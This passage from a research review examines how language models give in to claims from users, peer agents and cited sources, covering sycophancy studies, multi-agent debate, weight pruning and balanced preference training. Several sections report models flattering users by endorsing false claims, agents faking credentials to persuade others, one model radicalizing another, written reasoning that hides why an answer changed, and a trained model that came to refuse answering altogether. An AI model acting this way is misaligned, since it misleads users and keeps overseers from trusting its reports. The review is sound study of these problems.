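| A strong track record instead of a poor one | ×1.8 | ×2.4 | ×6.7 |
| A professor instead of an ordinary person | ×1.1 | ×1.0 | ×2.2 |

Moving a response to a different place in the prompt, without changing its label, had almost no effect. But a large change in the odds may change few answers. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had 40 model versions rate identical answers, and the ratings were only about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed the answer to the model itself. In a matched test of error correction, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under either label, so the test couldn't reveal a small difference. Ni found that showing the model a correct worked answer reduced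 the effect of a later false argument by about 16 points, whether the prompt presented the work as the model's own or as another participant's. Any extra benefit from presenting it as the model's own was too small for the experiment to detect.

Giving more weight to track record than to credentials makes sense under Bayes' rule, because past accuracy on similar questions is better evidence of whether the sender is right this time. In all three models, a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. But the track record was only a phrase in the prompt. An agent that can write its own description can claim a strong record as easily as a professorship, and these models would give the invented record more weight.

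A sender can also change its tone with no effort. When Ni replaced "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure" with a flat statement that the answer is B, errors rose by 16 points for a bare note and 27 for one with a false rationale. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) also found that stated confidence mattered across 14 models, while a user's claimed expertise barely did. Claims attributed to another AI moved models less than those from other outside sources. *Who Flips?* (2026) found no simple link between how confident a counterargument sounded and whether the model gave in. The model's own earlier hedging predicted this better. However, *Who Flips?* compared arguments that differed in many ways, so Ni's experiment, which changed only one sentence, is better evidence that tone has an effect.

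### Which models yield

The same message can persuade one model but not another. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models classify texts as positive or negative, detect sarcasm, and answer yes-or-no common-sense questions. Two models each chose a label and explained it. When they disagreed, one of them, the listener, read the other's label and explanation next to its own and decided again. The researchers repeated this ten times for each text and scored how far the listener's probabilities moved towards the other model's label, from 0 for no movement to 1 for a complete switch.

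In a comparison of the largest model from each of four families, average scores varied about twice as much between listeners (a standard deviation of 0.19) as between speakers (0.10). On the sarcasm task, Gemma 27B scored 0.89 as a listener and GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.28.

Being certain when working alone didn't protect a model from being swayed. For nearly every text, Gemma 27B chose the same label in all ten attempts, yet it was the most easily swayed. Across the four models and three tasks, more consistent models tended to yield more (rank correlation 0.61), although this rests on only twelve combinations. Being larger didn't reliably protect a model either. When small and large models of the same family disagreed, small Llama and Gemma models were at least as influential as their larger relatives, though small Qwen models were less so. Some models became more certain of their own label after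 reading a dissenting one, as Qwen 72B often did.

Further tests on the sarcasm task suggest that explanations affected the models differently. Without either side's explanations, Qwen 72B yielded far more to Llama 70B, scoring 0.53 instead of 0.13, while Llama yielded slightly less to Qwen. When Laustsen and colleagues swapped the labels and explanations of Llama 70B and GPT-OSS, so that each model saw its own work as the other's, both still gave more weight to what GPT-OSS had written.

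None of these scores reflects which model was right, so a model that yields often might be accepting good corrections. Exchanging views mostly improved accuracy on sarcasm and reduced it on sentiment. The models were also compressed versions of fairly old ones, so the ranking may not hold for current systems.

### Beliefs with no right answer

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model could push another towards more extreme views. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B played one of 3,309 characters, each based on the age, religion, politics and other traits of a real survey respondent. Another copy spent 30 turns trying to strengthen one of the character's beliefs. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how important the belief was, how much money and time they would give to it, and whether they would support violent protest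 or go to war for it.

The target became more extreme on every measure than it did in neutral conversations about the same belief. Building up a belief that already mattered to the character worked better than promoting one it considered unimportant, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The effect also spread to related beliefs. The influencer's tactics included flattery, emotional appeals, attacks on opponents and claims made without regard to evidence, but no tactic worked best on every measure.

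Because the targets were playing people, these results show how a model portrays a person under pressure. A model asked to play a believer might make the character increasingly fervent because that fits the conversation. Some targets dropped the role and replied that an AI has no feelings or money, but leaving out those replies didn't change the main result. Rewording the question about war changed the outcome on that measure. The experiment is relevant to agents that developers set up to represent a user's views, but it doesn't establish that the model would become more extreme when answering as itself.

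### What happens to a group

If models converge for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments, they can agree without getting closer to the truth. Batra and colleagues compared three rounds of group discussion with a simple majority vote on the copies' first answers. Discussion raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen and Gemma. On Llama the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

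All three copies also agreed on a wrong answer more often after discussion than after reflection. The rate was 9.8 percent of questions instead of 6.6 on Qwen, 19.2 percent instead of 11.8 on Llama, and 3.6 points higher on Gemma. Groups usually settled on the answer most of their members had started with. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups unanimously chose that same wrong answer 76 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 54 and 43 percent after reflection.

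The researchers also estimated how many independent opinions each group contained. Let ρ be the correlation between one copy being right and another being right. Three copies then carry as much weight in a vote as

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. The formula gives three if their errors are unrelated and one if they always succeed or fail together. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, twelve rounds of discussion left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 voters, and reflection left 1.70 to 2.10. The extra agreement was worth almost nothing as evidence, even though no member was trying to mislead the others. It didn't buy accuracy elsewhere either. Hao and colleagues found that exchanging full reasoning and reconsidering alone led to the same majority-vote accuracy, 77.35 percent, while the exchange used 57 percent more text.

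### Answers settled before the model writes

Models usually write out some reasoning before they answer. If they weigh a peer's argument in this reasoning, they shouldn't reach their new answer until they have written at least part of that reasoning. Batra and colleagues checked this with a forced-answer test.

To test whether a model had settled on its new answer before writing its reasoning, researchers take a response in which the model changed its answer and delete the reasoning. They keep everything the model had read, including its peers' messages and its own previous response. They then add the opening words of the final-answer line, so that the model must give an option next, and record which option is most probable. If it matches the new answer in the original response, they count the change as already settled. They repeat the test with 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the written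 reasoning restored.

| Changed answers already settled before any writing | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading other agents' responses | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| After reflection alone | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

To check that the forced answer didn't depend just on the length of the text before it, the researchers replaced Qwen's reasoning with a repeated neutral sentence about working carefully. The gap between discussion and reflection stayed large, at 47 points. When they instead inserted reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question, the gap shrank to 5 points, mainly because the reflection rate jumped to 48 percent, so this second check is hard to interpret.

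The low rates after reflection are unsurprising, because a model that has read nothing new has no obvious reason to change its answer before it starts writing. After discussion, between about half and two-thirds of the changes needed no writing, so the peers' messages were enough to produce them. In the remaining cases the forced answer differed from the eventual one, so the written reasoning may have made a difference.

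An early decision doesn't prove that the model ignored the argument, because reading an argument can involve reasoning. A person may see that a short proof works before writing a word, and a language model does a great deal of computation on a message before it replies. Batra and colleagues found signs of this by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. Blocking attention to the peers' messages at only the final step removed a minority of their influence. Blocking it at every step after the messages removed 80 percent of the influence on Qwen and all of it on the other two models. Most of the influence had therefore entered the model's processing before it chose an answer.

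It is less clear what that processing involves. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that when researchers detect an answer inside a model before it has written any reasoning, they may be detecting a representation of which option is plausible or valid, which would be a kind of assessment. But *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models reading a finished chain of reasoning tend to take the answer stated in it rather than retrace the steps. Either process could produce the early answers in the forced-answer test.

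### Whether written reasoning explains a change of mind

People who oversee AI systems often read a model's written reasoning to learn why it changed its answer. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted known facts. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's claim under one instruction and rejected it under another. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and compared the two pieces of reasoning using a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The similarity was 0.78, almost as high as the 0.82 for pairs that reached the same answer and far above the 0.14 for unrelated questions.

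In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki in both responses, but one response went along with a document that called him a politician and the other rejected it. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer. However, there were at most 13 pairs per model, and a similarity score can miss the one sentence that decides the answer.

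*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from models deciding whether to use a tool. The researchers could often predict the decision from the model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice, even though the researchers had caused it.

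Written reasoning sometimes determines a model's answer. On problems with several steps, *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models had the correct answer after their first step in fewer than 5 percent of the cases they eventually solved. But on forecasting questions, an immediate answer matched the reasoned one 67 percent of the time, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that reasoning mostly made the model more confident in a choice it already favoured. A model's account of why a peer convinced it is therefore more trustworthy when the problem is too long to solve immediately. Even then, the peer's message may already contain the steps that the model would otherwise have to write.

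### How to test whether a model responds to reasons

A direct test has to change only the quality of the reasons. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) come close. They asked a model whether the evidence supported a proposed answer, keeping the evidence and answer the same and varying only the accompanying rationale. When the instructions didn't mention checking the rationale, rewording it changed at most 2.5 percent of verdicts, while inserting a false name or date, or making it point to a different answer, changed 10 to 22 percent. When the instructions told the model to check the rationale, rewording changed at most 4 percent of verdicts and the other changes affected 34 to 55 percent.

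The model clearly responded to what the rationale said, and much more so when told to look at it. But it could have caught a false name by comparing the name with the evidence, without following the argument. It also missed many errors. In a small audit, human readers rejected or marked as unclear nine of ten corrupted rationales that the model had accepted.

A stricter test would use puzzles about invented facts, so that the model couldn't know the answer in advance. For each conclusion, researchers would write a valid argument and a copy with one broken step, matched for length, tone and source. Filler of the same length would serve as a placebo. They could also show the model a valid argument and a broken one for opposite conclusions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can yield to a one-sided argument without being able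 to evaluate it, but has to tell two arguments apart to consistently choose the better one.

Researchers could then run the forced-answer test on each version. If valid arguments changed the model's answer more than broken ones before it wrote anything, it must have assessed them while reading. If the difference appeared only as the model wrote, it would come from the written reasoning. If valid and broken arguments had the same effect even after the model had finished writing, the model would be responding to how an argument looks.

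## Why yielding to false claims and accepting corrections go together

If a model responds to how an argument looks, it will accept sound corrections and false claims for the same reasons, and making it more stubborn will make it accept fewer of both. Whether current models behave this way depends on why they yield. Researchers have mostly studied why models yield as part of sycophancy, especially factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a false claim because the user seems to believe it, though it would otherwise reject the claim.

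### Training on human approval

Developers often train assistants on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write responses that this model scores highly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that this training rewards agreement. All five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, were sycophantic. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

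To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people had preferred. Truthfulness helped too, and no single feature made more than about a 6-point difference to the probability that people preferred a response. The preference model for Claude 2 chose a well-written sycophantic response over a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually chose a correction that included an explanation over the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic response 45 percent of the time. Training increased some forms of sycophancy but not others, and the model was already sycophantic before this stage began.

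Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes the problem worse. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how hard training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a model agrees with a false claim with probability p, its odds of agreeing after training are

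p / (1 − p) × (average of e^(βr) over agreeing responses) / (average of e^(βr) over correcting responses).

Sycophancy increases whenever the second fraction is above 1. If it is 2, a model that agreed 20 percent of the time will agree 33 percent of the time. A model that almost never agreed will hardly change, so this explains how training amplifies sycophancy but not how it starts.

Newer data suggest that people's preference for agreement is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgments, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. People preferred the more agreeable of two responses more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right. Exceptions included a 23.4-point margin on false moral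 and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses. Human approval can therefore reward false agreement, but it seems too weak to explain sycophancy by itself.

### A bare assertion with too much weight

Itai Shapira is the first author of both papers, but *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) offers a different account. They argue that factual sycophancy is ordinary in-context updating in which the model gives too much weight to the user's unsupported claims. On this view the user is one source among many, and a model that learns to discount users will probably discount other sources too.

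Researchers gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly on its own. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The sentence attributed this answer to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

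The models followed false claims from all of these sources. Experts and reference works had far more influence than the user, who had somewhat more than a friend or other person without credentials. Models followed a source more often when told it was right 90 percent of the time than when told 50 or 20 percent. Tool results were especially influential, and most models were swayed nearly as easily when the user merely reported the result. When the user backed one wrong answer and a credible source backed another, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than to the user's.

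A model might also yield to a false claim to please the user who will see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The score depended only on correctness in both cases, and the user's false claim had about the same effect. The models had understood the difference, since they used it in a side task where the best choice depended on who would see the response.

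This is evidence against flattery aimed at an observer, but the approval account could still be right about where the behaviour came from. Training may leave a model with a habit of deferring regardless of who is reading. The extra weight models give to users over people without credentials also needs explaining. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found signs of both influences. Putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models, but unrelated personal context, in the form of a conversation with a different person, also raised it.

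### Models that resist users also resist experts

Shapira and colleagues next compared how often a model adopts an answer when the user suggests it and when a credible source does. For half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested one was correct.

| | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

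A test of sycophancy alone would favour Opus 5, but Opus 5 also ignored most suggestions from credible sources. The figures average over equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, so Opus 5 accepted at most 54 percent of the credible sources' corrections, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96 percent of their false suggestions. Neither model comes close to accepting the corrections while rejecting the false suggestions.

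Two models might differ in this way because one is more confident in its answers. To rule this out, the researchers also changed one model at a time, using system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user. With two smaller open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they also tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. The prompts mentioned only the user, yet they also made models less willing to follow credible sources. Larger drops in one rate tended to come with larger drops in the other, with a correlation of 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones. The correlation doesn't show that the two drops were the same size, so some methods may still lose fewer corrections than others.

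Opus 5 may also have been right to discount some of these sources, because most of the experts and textbooks existed only as phrases in the prompt. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, provide a better test because they gave models actual evidence, such as an encyclopedia passage containing the answer. They trained four small open-weight models to keep right answers when a user pushed back without giving a reason. This reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and data set. In 9 of those 12, the model also became worse at using evidence to correct its mistakes, either when the evidence came as a reference note or when the user presented it as their own view. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pressure 33 points less often but used the reference notes to correct itself 54 points less often. Training models both to resist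 unsupported pushback and to accept evidence only partly solved the problem.

### Removing a thousand weights

Two behaviours can rise and fall together without depending on the same parts of a model. Shapira and colleagues therefore disabled weights (the model's numerical parameters) that supported sycophancy and checked whether other kinds of updating got worse. They did this in five steps, separately for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

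1. They collected 512 cases in which the model gave up a right answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt.
2. They collected 512 examples of behaviour they wanted to keep. Half were factual questions without anyone's opinion, and half were general instructions.
3. For each weight w, they estimated how setting it to zero would change the loss on a response. The loss ℓ is minus the logarithm of the response's probability, so a higher loss means a less likely response. The estimate is −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ∂ℓ/∂w is how fast the loss changes as w increases.
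4. They averaged this estimate over the sycophantic cases to get a pruning score. For a preservation score, they averaged its size, ignoring the sign, over the behaviour they wanted to keep.
5. In each block of weights, they protected the 0.005 percent with the highest preservation scores. They ranked the others within their block by pruning score, took the 1,000 highest-ranked across the whole model, and set them to zero.

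For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the loss on a sycophantic response changes at a rate of −0.02 as the weight increases, removing the weight should raise the loss by 0.01 and make that response about 1 percent less likely. The 1,000 weights were about one in ten million of the eligible weights. None of the examples used to choose them contained an expert, a textbook, a tool result or a correct suggestion.

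After the pruning, Llama yielded 38 percent of the time instead of 57 on new questions with the same styles of user pressure, and Qwen 29 percent instead of 51. Both also yielded less to kinds of pressure that the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights, such as a user saying they wanted a particular answer. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. The targeted pruning caused only small losses in general abilities, such as a fall from 68 to 64 percent for Qwen on a broad test of academic knowledge. Both models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they hadn't entirely lost the ability to use context.

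However, they became less responsive to reliable sources. The next table shows how much less a claim moved the model towards the claimed answer, measured by the change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds).

| Who asserted what | Reduction in Llama-3.1-8B | Reduction in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 35% | 42% |
| User, right answer | 50% | 30% |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 40% | 36% |
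| Reliable source, right answer | 53% | 25% |

Pruning was meant to weaken the models' response to false user claims, but in Llama it weakened the response to reliable corrections more. Qwen did better, though it still lost a quarter of its response to reliable corrections.

The researchers then chose 1,000 weights again, using examples of models following reliable sources instead of the sycophantic cases. The new set shared 39 percent of its weights with the original in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen. A set chosen for recalling facts shared only about 1 percent, so the overlap doesn't arise only because both behaviours involve factual questions. But when the researchers chose weights for sycophancy several times using different examples, the sets shared 85 percent in Llama and 70 percent in Qwen. The overlap between sycophancy and useful updating was less than half of that. Changing the weights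 they don't share may alter one behaviour without the other, although different weights can contribute to the same computation.

Pruning requires access to a model's weights, so nobody has repeated the experiment on the four frontier models. The result also applies only to factual sycophancy. Pruning didn't consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their personal views. In Qwen, the average rate of overly positive feedback rose from 42 to 48 percent.

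### Giving the model room to reason

The link may be weaker when models can think before answering. Shapira and colleagues asked models for only the letter of an option. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen3-4B corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 percent of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, corrections rose by 31 percentage points to 43 percent, while abandonments rose by 6 points to 14 percent.

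Lee also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity just after the challenge, to predict which wrong answers a model would correct. Although it was trained only on questions the model had first answered wrongly, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon when replies were short, even after accounting for the model's confidence. When replies were long, it added nothing. This suggests that a general tendency to change answers drives both behaviours when a model has little room to reason, but not when it has more. The challenge contained no information, however, so the result concerns a model checking its own work. It doesn't show that reasoning would help a model tell false claims from good evidence in someone else's message.

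### Measuring how much of an update is sycophancy

The studies so far measure how far a model moves, but some movement may be reasonable, because an opinion can be evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate reasonable movement from sycophancy by asking a model for the probability of an outcome in three conditions. In the first, the model sees only a piece of evidence. In the second, a named stranger cites the evidence and believes the outcome will occur. In the third, the user cites it and believes this instead. If the model moves further for the user than for the stranger, Atwell and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy.

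Their descriptive measure is the change in log-odds from one condition to another. Their normative measure is the change in the model's error when someone adds an opinion. The error is the gap between the model's stated probability and the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates of how likely the outcome was beforehand and how likely the evidence would be with and without that outcome. Neither measure requires knowing the right answer, so both work for moral judgments as well as predictions.

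Suppose a model assigns a 40 percent probability to a negotiation ending in a deal. It then learns that both sides are willing to compromise, which it gives a probability of 60 percent if there will be a deal and 20 percent if there won't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a deal is now 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 67 percent.

| Condition | Stated probability of a deal | Log-odds | Distance from 67% |
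|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 70% | 0.85 | 3 points |
| A stranger expects a deal | 75% | 1.10 | 8 points |
| The user expects a deal | 85% | 1.73 | 18 points |

The descriptive measure of sycophancy is the gap between the last two rows, about 0.6. The normative measure is the 10 points of extra error. (Over many cases, Atwell and colleagues use the root mean square of the errors.)

All six models they tested shifted further toward an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a stranger. The extra shift ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.32 for the stranger's opinion and only 0.08 more for the user's. Most of the shift that would have counted as sycophancy in a simpler test of that model therefore also occurred with a stranger, as Shapira and colleagues' account would predict. The shift measured for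 the stranger may be too high or too low, though, because the wording also changed from "Suppose we know" the evidence to a person giving it as their reason. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between stranger and user.

The user's opinion increased the error when a model had moved too far on the evidence alone, and usually reduced it when the model had moved too little. The first finding follows from the definitions, since pushing an estimate further in the wrong direction must make it worse. The second means that removing sycophancy can leave a model that responds too little to evidence. If the model in the example had said 50 percent on the evidence alone and 65 percent when the user expected a deal, the user's opinion would have brought it closer to 67 percent, but for a bad reason.

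Atwell and colleagues also tried training Llama 3.2 1B to be more consistent with Bayes' rule. BayesSFT trains the model on its own most consistent estimates, and BayesDPO shows it pairs of estimates and rewards the more consistent one. Both methods reduced the Bayesian error. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO. But after BayesSFT, a stranger's opinion produced a shift of 0.66, whereas before it had almost no effect. The model now treated users and strangers more alike, but it still gave weight to unsupported opinions. When the researchers sampled each estimate five times, BayesSFT increased the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.34.

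Another remedy requires no training. The researchers adjusted a model's starting probabilities to match known outcomes, but this reduced the Bayesian error only if they also adjusted its later estimates accordingly.

The normative measure calculates the correct probability from the evidence alone, so it can count any weight the model gives to a knowledgeable user's opinion as an error. *Pander Score* (2026) reduces this problem by using questions on which users are very unlikely to know anything relevant that the model doesn't. A second weakness is that a model can be perfectly consistent while badly misjudging what the evidence implies.

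### Judging an update by its evidence or its outcome

Many studies count a change of answer as good if the new answer is right. Shapira and colleagues argue that the change should be judged by how well the new answer was supported at the time, because the model doesn't know the right answer when it decides. A model can follow good evidence to a wrong answer or reach the right one through an unsupported guess.

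Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 70 percent sure of the first. A source that is right 90 percent of the time names the second. The odds of the second answer go from 3/7 to 3/7 × 0.9/0.1 = 27/7, a probability of 79 percent, so the model should switch. That is the right decision even if the source turns out to be wrong this time. If the model had started out 99 percent sure of the first answer, the second would have reached only 8 percent, and the model should have kept the first.

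The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same experiment. In Shapira and colleagues' test of stated accuracy, every suggestion was wrong, including those from a source that the prompt described as 90 percent accurate. A model that reasonably believed the description would look gullible if judged by the outcome. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) has the reverse problem, because its simulated users said they weren't sure of the answers they suggested, but those answers were always right. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27 to 47 percent of these suggestions, which the paper treats as over-correction. Yet an unsure user's word is weak evidence, so rejecting some of the suggestions may have been reasonable.

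But judging by outcomes has advantages. Researchers can do it without agreeing on how strong each piece of evidence was, which is hard to establish in ordinary conversation. They can also use it to detect a model that repeatedly falls for convincing fabrications it could have checked. Ma and colleagues combine the standards by counting an update as rational only if the model received genuine evidence and reached the right answer. This works in their experiments because all their evidence supports the truth, but it leaves out cases where credible evidence is misleading.

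We can judge a general policy of yielding or holding firm by its outcomes over many questions, if the questions are representative. Lee gives a rule for whether challenging a model improves its accuracy. Let a be the share of questions the model first answers correctly, c the share of wrong answers it corrects after a challenge, and k the share of right answers it abandons. The challenge helps if (1 − a)c is greater than ak, or equivalently, if a is below c / (c + k). On one set of science questions, Qwen3-4B corrected 49.6 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 3.6 percent of its right ones, so the break-even accuracy was 93 percent. The model started at 86 percent and gained 4 points. With the same rates, a model that started at 95 percent would lose about 1 point.

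When another agent challenges a model by proposing an answer, the result also depends on how often that agent is right. A test with equal numbers of true and false suggestions can show whether the model tells them apart, but not how readily it should yield on a platform where only one message in twenty is false, or where most senders are trying to mislead it.

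## Training models to accept corrections and resist falsehoods

The obvious way to stop a model from yielding to false claims is to train it on examples of holding firm. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) uses examples that pair a question with a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. In each reply, the model names the tactic, says it is a rhetorical technique and not evidence, and keeps its original answer. None of the examples contains an argument that should change the model's answer.

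*Resist and Update* (2026) found that a model trained only to resist held firm every time against three styles of pressure it had never seen, but accepted just 1 percent of the updates it should have accepted. To avoid this, the trainer needs examples of good corrections as well as false claims, and a way to decide which reply is better in each conversation.

### Scoring replies in a tree

In 2024, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues proposed Persuasion-Balanced Training, a method for training models to accept corrections and resist falsehoods. They had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, argue over trivia questions with known answers.

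1. Each model first answers alone, so that they sometimes disagree.
2. The models then take turns. At each turn, the researchers prompt the speaker in several ways and keep every reply. A model that is trying to persuade argues from logic, from emotion or from its own credibility. A model on the receiving end has instructions either to defer to its partner or never to change its answer. The alternative replies turn the conversation into a tree.
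3. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
4. A reply earns one point if it gives the right answer, plus the scores of the replies directly beneath it, which already include everything further down.
5. Two replies to the same message form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring reply preferred. Another model filters out pairs whose answers don't really differ.
6. Most pairs teach resistance, so the researchers discard some of them until resisting and accepting are equally common.

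Here is a small made-up tree for the question of who sang three James Bond themes. Agent A has correctly answered Shirley Bassey, and agent B has answered Paul McCartney. A has three possible replies. If A doesn't give in, B has one last turn, with two possible replies.

| Reply | Own point | Points beneath it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A insists on Bassey | 1 | 1 (B's two replies are Bassey and McCartney) | 2 |
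| A says only that it disagrees | 0 | 1 (B's two replies are Bassey and McCartney) | 1 |
| A switches to McCartney | 0 | 0 (the models agree, so the branch ends) | 0 |
| B switches to Bassey on its last turn | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B insists on McCartney on its last turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the pair in which A either insists on Bassey or switches teaches the model to resist a wrong answer, and training on the pair from B's last turn teaches it to accept a correction. Because replies also earn points from later turns, one can score higher than another even when neither states the right answer. For example, "I disagree" scores higher than switching to McCartney because the right answer can still come up later.

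The scoring rule, taken literally, has a flaw because it adds points up instead of averaging them. If a mistaken agent concedes immediately, it earns one point and the branch ends. If it insists on its mistake and its partner then gives the right answer in two alternative replies, the mistaken reply earns two points. The rule would then train the agent to keep its error. It isn't clear how often this happened, but averaging the points would have avoided it.

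### Direct preference optimization

The researchers first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies, and then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Training on human approval usually requires a separate preference model to score replies. DPO does without one and adjusts the language model directly from the pairs. For each pair, it tries to reduce the loss

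−log σ( β × [ log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(other) / π₀(other)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply in that conversation, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the model and the copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other, the bracket rises to log 4, or 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. As the bracket grows, the pair has less and less effect on the model. With a larger β, smaller changes lower the loss by the same amount, which keeps the model closer to the copy.

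The loss depends only on which reply won, so a pair scored 2 to 0 counts the same as one scored 1 to 0. It also doesn't reflect why the preferred reply was better. The balance of the examples therefore matters a lot, because if every preferred reply keeps its original position, the model can reduce the loss simply by holding its position more often.

### What balanced training achieved

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. They tested each model on new trivia dialogues, half of which pushed it from a right answer towards a wrong one and half from a wrong answer towards a right one. The table shows results averaged across the three models.

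| Training | Keeps a right answer | Adopts a right answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 62% | 48.87% |
| Accept-only | 30% | 62% | 46% |
| Resist-only | 57% | 19% | 38% |
| Balanced | 65% | 63% | 63.88% |

A model that always held firm or always gave in would score 50 percent on this test. The untrained models did no better than that on average, so the trained models' average of 63.88 percent is a moderate success. The largest model reached 75 percent, even though its training dialogues came from the two smaller ones. Nearly all of the average gain came from keeping right answers. Accept-only training made the models more gullible, and only the 70B model got better at accepting corrections. Its rate of accepting them rose by about 5 points, but its rate of keeping right answers fell by 13.

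Resist-only training caused a different problem, lowering the model's accuracy even before it was challenged. Asking "Are you sure?" reduced the untrained 70B model's accuracy from 73 to 40 percent. After resist-only training, the question made almost no difference, but accuracy started at only 44 percent because in some training runs the model had learned to refuse to answer at all. With balanced training, accuracy was 73 percent both before and after the question. On a separate test in which an adversary argued for misinformation, balanced training reduced the rate at which the 70B model gave in from 61 to 23 percent. Resist-only training reduced it to 15 percent, as we would expect on a test that never rewards changing an answer.

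The researchers also paired the 70B model with the 8B model and let them discuss trivia questions until they agreed or ran out of turns. With two untrained models, the result depended on who spoke first. Both gave an answer before seeing the other's, so the first speaker was also the first to read its partner's answer. When the 70B model went first, the 8B model often talked it out of right answers, and the team scored 8.7 points lower than when the 8B model went first. Giving only the 70B model balanced training raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7 to 74.2 percent and removed most of the gap between the two orders. On yes-or-no questions that need some everyday reasoning, the gap shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8.

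Better listening may not explain all of the team's improvement. In 11 of 20 sampled conversations, the trained 70B model used repetition to persuade its partner. It also sometimes said it was 100 percent confident. These tactics help a team when the model using them is usually right, but a model that was wrong could use them too.

### Switching to the more plausible answer

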